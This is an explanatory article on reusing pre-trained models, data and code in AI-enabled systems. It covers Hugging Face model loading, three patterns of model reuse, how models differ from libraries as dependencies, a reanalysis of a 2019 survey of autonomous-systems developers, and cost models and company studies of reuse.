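# Reusing pre-trained models, data and code in AI-enabled systems: reported benefits and costs

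## What gets reused in an AI-enabled system, and how

An AI-enabled system is a software system in which at least one component uses artificial intelligence (AI), usually a trained model, alongside ordinary code. Examples include a help desk system that sorts incoming email by topic and a car that detects pedestrians. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (2021), a research survey, treats "AI-enabled system" and "AI-based system" as synonyms and requires only one AI component. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023) describes such a component as a distinct unit of software, made up of models, data and algorithms, that does a particular job. The AI part is often the smaller part of the system. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,928 open-source systems that use machine learning,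 the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, and found that they still consisted mostly of traditional source code.

Reuse means building a system with existing software, models or data instead of creating new ones. The oldest form is code reuse, in which a developer calls a library (a package of functions that others wrote and maintain) or copies source code into the project. Developers of AI-enabled systems can also reuse pre-trained models, which someone else has trained and which they can use as they are or adapt to a new task, and data, such as labelled photographs or log files, to train or test a model. According to Davis, Jajal and colleagues (2024) in *Reusing Deep Learning Models*, the supply chain for ordinary software consists of source code and outside components, while the one for deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) also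 includes datasets, training frameworks and pre-trained models. They say the main reason for reuse is to save the effort of designing a network and the computing bill for training it. A reused model still carries the effects of its training data, which the developer reusing it may never see.

### From the hub to the product

A model hub is a public site from which developers can download models and datasets. The best-known is Hugging Face, which held over one million models by 2024, according to *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the entries as version-controlled folders, so a publisher can change a model without changing its name.

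Suppose a company wants to sort customer emails in several languages by what the customers are asking for. A developer looks on the hub for a language model that covers those languages and reads its model card, in which the publisher describes the model's training, performance, limits and licence. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers its library for loading and running models, tells AI coding assistants to read the card too, because many models need particular arguments. If the developer chooses multilingual BERT, a language model from Google, one line of Python loads it: `AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained("bert-base-multilingual-cased")`.

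According to Hugging Face's *Philosophy* page, `from_pretrained()` downloads the files a model needs, unless the machine already has them. These include the configuration, which lists settings such as the number of layers, and the weights, which are the numbers set by training and make up the largest part. A second, similar call fetches the tokenizer, which holds the model's vocabulary and turns text into the numbers the network takes as input.

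Hugging Face's *Loading models* guide describes a model's architecture as its skeleton and calls the weights for a given architecture a checkpoint. The Transformers library already contains the code for common architectures, and the "Auto" part of the loading call picks the right code from the model's name or path, as Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* page explains. Code for custom models comes from the hub and runs on the developer's own machine, which the developer has to permit explicitly. The *Loading models* guide advises extra caution with this code even though the hub scans for malware.

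In the basic procedure, the library builds the skeleton with random weights, loads the downloaded weights into it and places the result on the processor. Because the call specifies "sequence classification", the library also adds a head, a small final part of the network that turns its internal representation of a text into a score for each category. Multilingual BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so the new head starts with random weights and its scores are meaningless at first. The developer therefore fine-tunes the model, training it further on emails that staff have already labelled. This training can adjust every weight, or leave the lower layers frozen and adjust only the upper ones, which takes less computation. If someone had already published a checkpoint for sorting such emails, the developer could have used it without further training.

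The developer next tests the model on emails that were not used in the fine-tuning, then deploys it by connecting it to the mail system and deciding what happens to emails with low scores. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) defines such a system as including a monitoring component, which raises an alert when, for example, incoming data drift past a set limit.

Yasmin and colleagues derived ten stages of model reuse from 401 open-source projects: loading, adaptation, data processing, prompting, feature engineering, fine-tuning, inference (running the model on new inputs), post-processing, evaluation and delivery. Most are optional, but every pipeline included fine-tuning, inference or both. In 59% of the pipelines, the model turned inputs into numerical features for a later step, such as search or clustering. Only 20% generated text, images or other content. Generation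 probably has a larger share now, because the project files date from February 2024 and most of the models from 2019 to 2022. Projects adapted models far more often than they used them as is.

### Three patterns of model reuse

Davis and colleagues divide model reuse into three patterns, according to what the developer takes over and what work remains.

Conceptual reuse means reusing an idea. A developer reads in a research paper how a network works and builds a new version, perhaps because the licence rules out using the original, or because the project has to use the TensorFlow framework and the original exists only in PyTorch. The developer doesn't need the original's trained weights, but has to train the new version and check whether it matches the published results, which is hard when research prototypes lack rigorous tests and adequate documentation.

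In adaptation reuse, developers modify a trained model for a different task, as with the email sorter. Besides fine-tuning, they use knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

Deployment reuse means taking a model that already does the job and making it run in a different environment. For example, a developer who wants to run a published object detector on a small camera may have to convert it from one framework's format to another and compile it for the camera's chip. One project can contain all three patterns. Davis and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that develops its own version of a decision-making component, builds on someone else's trained feature extractor, and converts the finished model for specialised hardware.

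Adaptation seems to be the most common form of reuse, at least in science. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, used a language model to classify 1,833 natural-science papers that reuse pre-trained models. It labelled 1,329 of them as adaptation, about seven in ten, against 318 as deployment and 50 as conceptual reuse. The count for conceptual reuse is probably too low, because an earlier filter removed every paper that did not reuse a pre-trained model, and a team can rebuild a network from its description without reusing one. The researchers also compared only 20 of the language model's responses with their own annotations, revising the prompts until agreement reached 90%.

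Company figures give a rough idea of the scale of reuse outside science. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that others had made more than 300,000 derivative models from its Qwen models.

### How a model differs from a library

A dependency is an outside component that a system needs in order to work. Developers have long experience with one kind, the code library. One sentence can state what a library's sorting function does for every possible list, and a programmer who doubts the result can read the code. Nobody can write such a sentence for a neural network that sorts email into categories. People wrote the code that runs the network, but the category it assigns to an email depends on millions of weights learned in training. *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (2020) traces this to developers setting a goal and training a model to work out the answer, instead of starting from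 a specification as a programmer would. They end up with a collection of examples and the model's measured error rate on them.

Sens and colleagues call models "unreliable functions" for this reason. "Unreliable" here means that a model's output may be wrong for an input nobody has tried, even though many models always return the same output for the same input.

Yasmin and colleagues call code libraries "Software Dependencies 1.0" and trained models "Software Dependencies 2.0". With a library, the developer has to keep track of a name and a version. With a model, they argue, the developer also has to keep track of where it came from, how the project adapted it and which other models it works with (about half of their 401 projects used more than one). They draw these contrasts, among others:

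| | Library (1.0) | Pre-trained model (2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| What determines behaviour | Code that people wrote | Learned weights, together with settings, fine-tuning and other models in the pipeline |
| What the project takes in | Code, often with little setup | Code plus weights, tokenizer and configuration |
| Where the project declares it | A central list, such as `requirements.txt` | Often only in the source code, or scattered over several files |
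| Replacement | Rare, because interfaces are rigid | Often feasible within a family of similar models |

When a developer replaces a model with a similar one, the program will usually still run without errors, and only a test on realistic inputs will show whether its answers have become worse. An update by the model's publisher can have the same effect. Developers can guard against such updates by giving `from_pretrained()` an exact revision to load, but Yasmin and colleagues found a stated version in only 47 of the 401 projects (12%). Only 85 projects listed all their models anywhere outside the source code. It is less clear how much harm this does, since, as Yasmin and colleagues acknowledge, developers seldom name versioning among their main problems with models.

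The line between 1.0 and 2.0 is not sharp either. Some conventional programs use randomness, and plug-ins can interact in complicated ways. Yasmin and colleagues accept such counterexamples but argue that the label is still useful for analysis because reused models routinely combine these difficulties.

Developers also handle models and libraries differently over time. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. Models changed in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about one in seven, which is a third of the rate for libraries. This could be because models need less upkeep, or because developers hesitate to change a component whose behaviour they cannot predict. One documented reason for adding a model was to test or benchmark the one already in use, which is consistent with models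 lacking a specification. The researchers did not find this motive for libraries.

### Two meanings of "model"

In older surveys of reuse, "model" often means a design model, a sense the word had in software engineering before trained models became common. A design model is a description of a system that engineers draw up before or during programming, such as a diagram in the Unified Modeling Language (UML) or a block diagram in Simulink, a MathWorks tool. Tools can generate code from some design models. Unlike a trained model, a design model need not involve any learning from data.

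*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey on autonomous systems, such as drones and spacecraft, and the reuse of software in them. The questionnaire has an item for reusing "software models" and, under data reuse, separate items for offline training data and for training a machine-learning model. Respondents used the design tools Simulink and Rational Rhapsody, and UML was their most common modelling standard. Machine learning played a part in only 12% of the autonomous components they described. A high figure for "model reuse" in this survey may therefore reflect design models, and is not evidence about downloading trained networks.

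Even within machine learning, people use "model" to mean either the architecture or the checkpoint, as Hugging Face warns in its loading guide. Two projects that both "use BERT" may therefore share an architecture but have entirely different weights.

### Kinds of evidence about reuse

Researchers mostly learn whether reuse saved time or improved a product by asking the people involved. Surveys put the same questions to many developers and produce percentages, which depend on who answers and what they remember. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, mailing lists and conferences, and suggest that with more than 100 respondents individual biases cancelled out. Random lapses of memory could plausibly cancel out, but a bias that most respondents share, such as a wish to see their own projects in a good light, would not. Interviews reach fewer people but allow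 follow-up questions, so they are better for explaining a choice than for showing how common it is.

Users and developers file issue reports when something in a project breaks or is missing. They write them at the time of the problem, so the reports depend less on memory. Banyongrakkul and colleagues used issue reports in *From Release to Adoption* (2025) to examine how developers cope with reused models, and they report that bugs involving such models stayed open longer than software defects in general. People don't file reports about models that work at the first attempt, so these records can show what goes wrong and for how long, but not how often reuse fails.

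Repository mining uses a program to search large numbers of public code projects. The usual method looks for telltale code, such as an import of the Transformers library followed by a call to `from_pretrained()`. It records what developers did rather than what they say in interviews, but it rarely reveals why they did it. The sample depends heavily on the filters used. Sens and colleagues began with 754,161 repositories that depended on one of three machine-learning libraries, of which 405,091 were written mainly in Python. After they removed copies, projects with fewer than 100 stars (a mark of approval from users) and projects with under 5,000 lines of Python, 2,928 remained. Results from such a sample describe fairly popular open-source software and provide little evidence about companies' closed systems. A search for these libraries can also miss products that call a commercial model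 over the internet.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) uses cumulative downloads from the model hub Hugging Face as its main measure of adoption, and also tracks which models developers fine-tune. Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads of its models in the six months to August 2026. But downloads are weak evidence that a model is used in finished products. A test server that starts afresh each night may download the same files every time, while a company that downloads a model once can serve millions of customers with it.

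## What developers reported in a survey on reuse

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues asked developers of autonomous systems whether reuse had changed their productivity or the quality or cost of their software. Of the 30 who answered, 63% reported higher productivity, 40% higher quality and 37% lower cost, while 23% said quality had fallen. The researchers collected the answers between 25 April and 20 June 2019 and published them in June 2025. Few of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, so the results are better evidence about reuse in aerospace software than about reuse of trained models.

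### Who answered

Two of the four researchers work at West Virginia University and two at NASA sites, and NASA's software assurance programme funded the work. The researchers wanted to know how organisations build autonomous systems, which is hard to study because much of the software is proprietary. An autonomous system has one or more components that can act with little or no human control, such as software that steers by camera or software that diagnoses faults on a spacecraft.

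The researchers approached their own contacts, mailing lists and conferences, and emailed more than 300 authors of research papers on autonomy. They also relied on snowballing, in which people who receive an invitation pass it on. This is a practical way to find specialists, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and people particularly interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. The survey was anonymous, which may have made it easier to admit to failures, and respondents could skip any question.

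Of the 129 people who started the questionnaire, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering, in which engineers develop software from design models. The questionnaire ended for the other 19 after they reported having neither kind of experience. Either kind was enough to continue, so some of the 110 may never have worked on an autonomous system.

Of the 99 respondents who named their industry, 40% worked in space, 16% in aviation, 13% in the military and 9% in the car industry. In an earlier survey on model-based engineering by some of the same researchers, 33% came from the car industry. The researchers suspect that car companies' confidentiality rules kept people from taking part this time. Of the 97 respondents who rated how serious a failure of their software would be, 45% chose "catastrophic" or "hazardous", the two highest grades in an aviation standard,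 and another 39% chose "major".

Fewer people answered as the questionnaire went on. Sixty-nine people said where the code for their autonomous functions came from, 38 described individual autonomous components, and about 30 answered the questions on reuse. Only people who said their project had reused software, data or other artefacts saw the reuse questions, so some of the drop reflects projects without reuse. But only 41 people answered a later certification question that was open to everyone, so most of the missing 80 had probably stopped or begun skipping questions. Their experience of reuse could have been better or worse than that of the people who continued.

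The filter also removed any team that considered reuse, found it too difficult and wrote everything itself. Of the 69 people who described the origin of their autonomous code, over a third said they wrote it from scratch (36% for code used in development, 38% for code in the deployed system). Another 43% used existing libraries during development, more often customised than unchanged. Some of the teams that wrote their own code may have had good reasons to avoid reuse, but the results exclude those reasons if the teams reused nothing else.

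Among the 30 developers who reused something, code was the most common material. For autonomous components, 63% said that at least 30% of the code was reused. Half said the same of "software models", which in this survey are mostly design models, and 39% said it of telemetry (measurements sent back by a vehicle) and log files. The figures were similar for the other parts of their systems, except that those parts reused much less training data. The answer options were "30% or more", "less than 30%" and "not applicable", so the survey doesn't distinguish a project that reused a third of its code from one that reused nearly all of it.

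### Productivity, quality and cost

The questions on benefits let respondents report a change in either direction. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues give the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Better | About the same | Worse | 95% interval for "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 19 (63%) | 6 (20%) | 4 (13%) | 46–78% |
| Quality | 12 (40%) | 10 (33%) | 7 (23%) | 25–58% |
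| Cost | 11 (37%) | 10 (33%) | 8 (27%) | 22–54% |

For cost, "better" means lower. One person chose "not applicable" on each question.

With 30 answers, one person changing their mind moves a result by more than three percentage points. The last column shows how much chance alone could matter if the 30 were a random sample. It uses Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula. If a share *p* of *n* people give an answer, the 95% interval is

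(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For productivity, *p* is 19/30 and *n* is 30. The formula gives a midpoint of 62% and a margin of 16 points, so the interval runs from 46 to 78%. The true share of developers who gain productivity could be slightly under half or more than three quarters. For the seven people who reported lower quality, the interval runs from about 12 to 41%. Reuse might harm quality in one project in eight or in two out of five, which would call for very different amounts of caution.

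The direction of the productivity result is more certain than its size. Among respondents who saw a change, 19 reported a gain and four a loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand. On the same assumption, a split at least as uneven as the 12 to 7 for quality would occur more than a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 11 to 8 for cost about two thirds of the time. The survey therefore supports the claim that developers who reuse software are more likely to feel more productive than less productive, but it can't settle whether reuse usually improves quality or saves money.

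These calculations account only for random sampling error, not for how the researchers found people or for the many who dropped out before the reuse questions. Colleagues from one project may also have answered separately, since the invitations spread through professional contacts and the answers were anonymous. If so, the 30 answers describe fewer than 30 projects, and the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers regard their samples as fairly large, citing the 110 respondents and the 58 autonomous components that respondents described, but neither number applies to the reuse questions.

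The answers are also judgements from memory. To say that reuse raised productivity, a developer has to compare the finished project with a version built without reuse, which in most cases nobody built. Someone who wrote code to connect a reused navigation library may remember that work clearly but can only guess how long a new library would have taken. Cost may be harder still to judge, because many respondents may never have seen a budget. Of the 34 people who gave their role in the project, 21 worked on design, 17 on research and only 12 or 13 on project management (people could choose several roles).

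The same 30 people answered the questions about productivity and cost. Nineteen reported higher productivity and only 11 reported lower cost, so at least eight reported a gain in productivity without a fall in cost. The researchers were surprised that so few reported savings, but point out that someone always has to invest in preparing software before others can reuse it. A team can also finish its own work faster but pay more later to keep the reused part up to date.

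### Drawbacks and difficulties

The researchers asked one question about negative aspects of reuse and another about difficulties that arose because of it. Respondents rated how serious each problem was. The table shows the share and approximate number of respondents who rated each problem moderate or major.

| Problem | Moderate or major | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative aspects** | | |
| Hindering new ideas | 25% | 7 |
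| Added complexity | 25% | 7 |
| Cost of sustaining reuse | 21% | 6 |
| **Difficulties** | | |
| Uncertain operating conditions or environment | 40% | 11 |
| Verifying and validating reused software | 34% | 10 |
| Lack of planning for reuse in advance | 32% | 9 |
| Integrating reused parts into the development environment | 31% | 9 |
| Lack of information about reused software | 28% | 8 |

Seven people rated hindering new ideas as a major or moderate problem, and seven said the same of added complexity. For new ideas, four chose major and three chose moderate, while for complexity, one chose major and six chose moderate. Nobody rated the cost of sustaining reuse as major. Four people is a small number, and the ratings don't establish whether their projects produced fewer new ideas or whether they would have liked more freedom in the design. A few respondents added other problems, including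 missing documentation and the difficulty of getting patches through a formal design process. The difficulty with patches probably reflects the industries in the sample, since a small web company can often install a patch without a formal review.

Between 31 and 40% of respondents saw no negative effect, depending on which aspect they were rating. The share with no complaints about any aspect may be well below 31%, because a person could see no effect on new ideas and still find that reuse made the system more complicated.

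The 63% who reported higher productivity include those who saw only a small increase, while the 25% who reported added complexity exclude those who saw only minor problems. The two figures therefore don't show that benefits were two and a half times as common as drawbacks. If 25% rated a drawback moderate or major and at most 40% saw no effect, at least 35% gave it a milder rating or marked it "not applicable". With minor problems counted, the share who noticed a given drawback could be as high as 60 to 69%, close to the share who noticed a productivity gain.

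The order of the difficulties is also uncertain, because only about three people separate the first from the last. For uncertain operating conditions, 11 answers out of 28 give an interval of roughly 24 to 58%, and for lack of information, eight out of 29 give 15 to 46%. The ranges overlap so much that a second survey of the same size could easily reverse the order. The answers do support the conclusion that each difficulty was a substantial problem for a sizeable minority.

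Uncertain operating conditions cause trouble in autonomous systems whether or not developers reuse anything. A drone, for example, has to cope with unexpected wind even if its developers wrote all the code themselves. In another part of the questionnaire, Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues asked about the challenges of building each autonomous component, without reference to reuse. Respondents reported moderate or major difficulty with an uncertain environment for 57% of the components, and with system complexity for 67%. Some of the 11 people who blamed reuse for difficulty with uncertain conditions may therefore have been describing a problem they would have had anyway. Reuse can add to the problem when a component comes from a project with different conditions, but the survey can't separate the two causes.

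Schumann and He (2020), in *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, give an example of why such conditions are hard to specify. (Johann Schumann was also one of the survey's researchers.) An engineer might require a damaged spacecraft to keep its battery above 10 volts "in all unforeseen circumstances". Testers can't fully check this, because they can only try circumstances that someone has foreseen. A developer who reuses a component with such a requirement therefore has no complete list of the conditions in which it works, even if its makers documented everything they knew.

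### Checks on reused parts, and bugs

Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The researchers asked whether respondents had "specifically" verified and validated the reused artefacts. Only 19% said yes, 56% said no and 25% chose "not applicable". That amounts to about six, 18 and eight people. (The researchers list 33 respondents for this question, but the percentages fit 32.)

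Unlike the questions on benefits, this one went to everyone still taking part, including people whose projects had reused nothing, many of whom presumably chose "not applicable". Excluding the "not applicable" answers, six of 24 people (25%) had specifically checked the reused parts. That is still low for a group in which so many worked on safety-critical systems, and lower than the 56% who had specifically checked their autonomous functions.

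The 56% who said they had not specifically verified the software they reused may still have tested it as part of the whole system. For example, a team that flew a drone on 200 test flights with a borrowed navigation library would have tested the library too, but could truthfully answer that it had not specifically verified it. Such tests can miss a fault in a reused part that appears only in unusual conditions. Of the 36 people who said which qualities of their software they had checked, 83% had checked its performance and 78% its correctness. Security is a clearer gap, because only 11% had checked it.

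Eight of the 32 respondents (25%) reported bugs due to reuse, and 53% said they had found none. Respondents attributed these bugs to version conflicts, incompatibilities, unintended effects of adapting existing software, and uncorrected bugs from an earlier release. By comparison, 28% (nine respondents) reported bugs specific to autonomous functions, and 9% reported bugs due to model-based engineering.

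Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues call the figure for reuse surprisingly high and contrast it with the usual assumption that reuse greatly reduces the number of bugs. The figure is compatible with that assumption, because the survey question measured how many people had found at least one bug due to reuse, not how many bugs they found, and there was no matching question about newly written code. Suppose a team finds two bugs in a library it reuses, but would have had 20 in a library it wrote itself. The team would truthfully answer that it had found bugs due to reuse, even though reuse had left it with 18 fewer bugs. To test the assumption, researchers would have to count bugs in reused and new code of similar size and difficulty.

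The researchers recommend that teams verify reused artefacts, and that the people who prepare software for reuse supply documentation, any certification and tests made for that component. This advice is sensible given the causes respondents named. A test that runs the reused part together with the project's other libraries can expose many version conflicts before release. But the survey doesn't show how well such checks work, since the researchers don't report whether the six people who had done them found fewer bugs. Those people may even have found more, because checking tends to uncover bugs.

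### What the answers can say about trained models

Only about seven of the 58 autonomous components (12%) used machine learning. Rule-based methods were the most common at 35%, followed by planning systems at 22% and statistical methods at 18%. The low use of machine learning surprised the researchers, given how much attention it was getting in 2019. They suggest that this low use could explain why so many teams wrote their code from scratch, since teams that train neural networks usually use a ready-made framework such as TensorFlow.

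Schumann and He explain these categories. In a rule-based system, developers decide in advance what the software should do in each situation. One example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. Planning systems carry out a sequence of actions, such as firing a thruster and then taking a photograph, and some can change the sequence during a mission. Statistical methods include the Kalman filter, a long-established way of estimating a vehicle's position and other quantities from imperfect sensor readings.

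An expert can usually understand each rule in a rule-based system, although checking thousands of rules for contradictions is hard. Many of the survey's respondents who complained about a lack of information may have wanted a better manual or clearer code comments. Someone reusing a trained network would not learn from either of these what data its makers had trained it on.

Schumann and He also distinguish offline learning, in which developers train the model before deployment and then freeze its weights, from online learning, in which the system continues to learn while it operates. The pre-trained models on Hugging Face are an example of offline learning. About five of the components in the survey (9%) used offline learning, and about two (3%) used online learning. Those five may not have involved a reused model, because a team can train and freeze its own network. The researchers also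 don't report the answers on reuse separately for people who used machine learning, so it may be that none of the 19 people who reported higher productivity had ever reused a trained model.

The researchers also didn't ask about benefits and drawbacks separately for each type of material. A respondent who had reused code, design models and flight logs gave one answer for all of them, so the 63% doesn't show which kind of reuse helped.

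The general pattern might still hold for trained models, with a gain in productivity, less certain effects on quality and cost, and extra work to check and integrate what others made. There are reasons to expect both larger benefits and larger drawbacks. Reusing a trained model can save the expense of training as well as the time spent writing code, but the model's behaviour is harder to specify and therefore to verify. The survey doesn't show how these effects balance, and its percentages are not estimates for projects that use models from a hub.

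The answers may also be out of date. In 2019, developers of autonomous systems had little official guidance on machine learning. The European aviation safety agency published its first guidance on certain machine-learning applications in 2021 and extended it in 2023. In 2024, the engineering body IEEE published a standard on designing autonomous systems to fail safely. More teams may now use machine learning or check the parts they reuse.

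Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues planned to repeat the survey and look particularly at whether the challenges and the use of machine learning had changed over six years. No results from the repeat had appeared by early December 2026.

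## Where the savings come from and when they fail to appear

Reusing a component saves the work of making it, but the developer still has to find, adapt, test and update it. The saving depends on how much work this takes compared with building the component.

Reusing a trained model usually saves most by avoiding the first training run, which one organisation pays for and many others can use. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports the electricity used to train K2, a language model with 65 billion weights. Pre-training, the long first stage, took about 430.8 megawatt-hours, with 480 graphics processors running for roughly 100 days. The developers used another 129.3 megawatt-hours dealing with sudden jumps in the model's error. Fine-tuning then took 240 processors five days and used 10.8 megawatt-hours. Someone who downloads K2 and fine-tunes it on the same scale therefore uses about 2% of the electricity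 needed for the whole process. But few companies would have trained such a model themselves. Without reuse, most would have settled for something smaller or dropped the project, so they gain a capability more than they save money.

*Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) estimates that training models from scratch on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has emitted about 2,429 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, the yearly footprint of some 514 people. Sharing trained weights could have avoided only part of these emissions, because many researchers train on ImageNet to test a new architecture or training method, for which no trained weights exist yet.

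Fine-tuning takes less data and energy than full training because the network has already learned much of what it needs. A network trained on millions of photographs can pick out edges, textures and shapes, so a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to teach it which of these matter for a new task. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a research review, the few published figures consistently indicate that fine-tuning uses much less energy than full training. The review adds that fine-tuning many separate versions may still use considerable energy in total.

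Reuse can also reduce the testing a project needs. If a thousand projects use the same library, their developers have probably found and reported many of its faults, and one correction helps them all. This works less well for trained models. A user who gets a wrong answer can't point to a faulty line of code, and the publisher may have to retrain the model to fix the problem.

### A cost model

Reuse is cheaper than building as long as

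*F* + *A* + *T* + *mt* < *B*

where *F*, *A* and *T* are the costs of finding, adapting and testing the component, *B* is the cost of building and testing a new one, *m* is the extra upkeep per month and *t* is the number of months in use. "Extra" upkeep means upkeep beyond what a self-built component would need.

In an invented example, a delivery company wants software that recognises damaged parcels in photographs. Building it would take 100 working days. Reusing an existing model takes 35: five to find it, 20 to adapt it and ten to test it. Reuse has therefore saved 65 days when the software goes live. If the reused model needs 2.5 more days of upkeep a month than a self-built one, the saving is gone after 65 ÷ 2.5 = 26 months, and from then on building would have taken less work overall. With one extra day a month, the saving would last more than five years. If the reused model needs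 less upkeep than a self-built one, *m* is negative and the saving grows.

The result also depends on how long it takes to build from scratch. If an AI coding agent cut that time from 100 days to 40 and changed nothing else, reuse would save only five days, and upkeep would use up that saving in two months.

The example assumes that the company finds a suitable model. *Measuring the Benefits of Software Reuse*, an article from the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, gives a formula that allows for failed searches. In simpler notation, the average saving as a share of building cost is

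*s*(1 − *a*/*b*) − *f*/*b*

where *s* is the share of searches that end in reuse, *a* is the cost of integrating the component, *b* is the cost of building it and *f* is the cost of a search. The article drops the last term because a search typically takes under five minutes, while the component would take more than eight hours to build. That may be fair for a small piece of code, but comparing trained models can take days. Suppose the delivery company needs many such components and half its five-day searches fail. With 30 days of adapting and testing after each successful search, the formula gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) − 0.05 = 0.30. The average saving falls from 65 days per component to 30.

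Someone also has to make the component reusable. A common rule of thumb for ordinary code is that reusing a component takes about 0.2 times as much effort as writing it for a single project, and writing it for reuse takes about 1.5 times as much. If the ordinary version takes 100 days, the reusable one takes 150 and each further project needs 20. Two projects then take 170 days instead of 200, so a single reuse is enough to save time. But if each reuse takes 80 days because the projects differ a lot, the company needs four projects to save time. A developer who downloads a model from a hub doesn't have to make it reusable, because the publisher has already done that work.

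*Aligning the economic modeling of software reuse with reuse practices*, a thesis chapter, cites far more optimistic reports that some organisations cut development costs and time to market at least tenfold. If reuse costs 0.2 times as much as writing new code, even a product made entirely of reused parts would be only five times cheaper, so tenfold savings need unusually cheap reuse. According to the chapter, reuse doesn't reduce costs automatically, because companies have to set up processes and standards and allow for differences between related applications.

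Krüger and Berger (2020) compared copying and modifying code with building a shared platform from which a company derives its products, in *An empirical analysis of the costs of clone- and platform-oriented software reuse*. They confirmed that developing for a platform costs more at first but makes later reuse cheaper. To their surprise, they also found that passing a change on to all the products can cost more with a platform. This would raise *m* in the formula above.

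### Reuse inside companies

The costs of finding and adapting software depend heavily on how a company works. *Comparing reuse practices in two large software-producing companies* (Bauer and Vetrò, 2016) draws on questionnaires and interviews with 138 developers from 2012 to 2015. The paper calls the companies G and U, but the questionnaire in its appendix shows that G is Google. U, which chose to stay anonymous, has about 6,000 employees and sells business information software. Both companies mainly reused ordinary code written in-house.

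| Benefit of reuse | Google | Company U |
|---|---|---|
| Faster development | 29 of 32 (91%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Less maintenance | 22 of 32 (69%) | 26 of 59 (44%) |
| Higher code quality | 15 of 32 (47%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |

Only the first two results for Google differ significantly from an even split. Bauer and Vetrò attribute the contrast to shared infrastructure and a uniform way of working. Google kept its code in one central repository, required code reviews and gave developers advanced search tools. U had several local repositories, and its departments worked separately and in different ways. Only 14 of 59 respondents at U said they could readily read source code from across the company, and only nine of 63 said existing material was easy to find, although 58 of 63 said they tried to reuse it in their everyday work. In the cost model, *F* and *A* were high at U.

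The difference in benefits is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the questions differed. Google's developers ticked the benefits they had experienced. Developers at U said how often each benefit occurred, and Bauer and Vetrò counted only "regularly" and "always". A developer who occasionally worked faster because of reuse could therefore be counted as benefiting at Google but not at U. The respondents may also have been unusual. Only 39 of the 600 people invited at Google returned the questionnaire, and most of them favoured reuse, while many at U used the study to express their disappointment. The companies also differed in age, hierarchy and release schedules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of infrastructure.

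Even with Google's good infrastructure, 18 of 32 respondents had difficulty finding the right component, and 24 of 33 said a lack of reuse had led to duplicate implementations.

In a smaller study, *Reuse in Contemporary Software Engineering Practices*, Chen, Badampudi and Usman (2022) interviewed six people at S-Group Solutions, a Swedish company with 65 employees that makes geographical information systems. The interviewees named six extra costs of making software reusable. The most common was coordination with other teams, which four of them mentioned. The others were design, approval, documentation, repetitive set-up code and building tools to support reuse. They also named four costs of reusing software: checking the risks and licences of outside components, learning how a component works, debugging it, and coordinating with open-source developers, which can mean waiting for a fix.

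They listed eight benefits against these ten costs. Five of the six interviewees mentioned better quality, and one said reused components were "more or less tested" and contained fewer bugs than new ones. Four said reuse shortened development, and the tester said familiar code needed less testing. Most interviewees thought the benefits outweighed the costs, but the study measured neither. The software architect who had led the company's introduction of reuse helped choose the interviewees, was one of them and later reviewed the findings, so critics of reuse may have had little chance to be heard.

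S-Group knew that it reused nearly 40% of its code, and its project manager saw such a figure as one way to gauge the time saved. *Software Reuse*, Frakes and Terry's survey of reuse metrics, treats measures of the amount of reuse and cost-benefit models as separate categories. The distinction matters because the saving is smaller than the share of code reused. If reused code costs 0.35 times as much as new code, as in the parcel example, a 40% share saves 26% of the development cost. The cost of making the code reusable and any extra upkeep would reduce this further. The project manager also suggested asking developers for two estimates, one for an ordinary component and one for a reusable version, which would be more informative.

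### What users of pre-trained models report

There is less direct testimony about savings from trained models. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus et al., 2024) analysed 455 discussions from Hugging Face's forum and counted 514 instances of benefits, but most were benefits of having a community. An expert explained something or offered a solution in 262 cases, people worked on a problem together in 141, and someone acknowledged help in 76. The counts don't show how much time or money anyone saved by reusing a model.

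Free help can lower the cost of adapting a pre-trained model, but it often fails to arrive. Users marked an answer as accepted in only 11% of the discussions Taraghi and colleagues studied, or 16% when written signs of acceptance are included. Some of the remaining users may have solved their problem without saying so. The most common difficulties were using and understanding models (14% of 737), training them (12%) and managing memory and performance (11%). Of the 72 resolved problems, the researchers traced 42 to users' lack of knowledge, for example of programming or of Hugging Face's libraries. A team new to machine learning will therefore probably spend longer on adaptation than an experienced one.

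Synovic and colleagues found that 39% of 4,656 natural science papers using deep learning reused a pre-trained model. They suggest that scientists adapt existing models to avoid the cost of training from scratch. This is plausible, but they didn't ask the scientists about their reasons. The scientists behind the other 61% may have found no suitable model, or needed only a small network that was cheap to train. The researchers also mention informal conversations with scientists who hesitated to reuse models because of biases from the original training.

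### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

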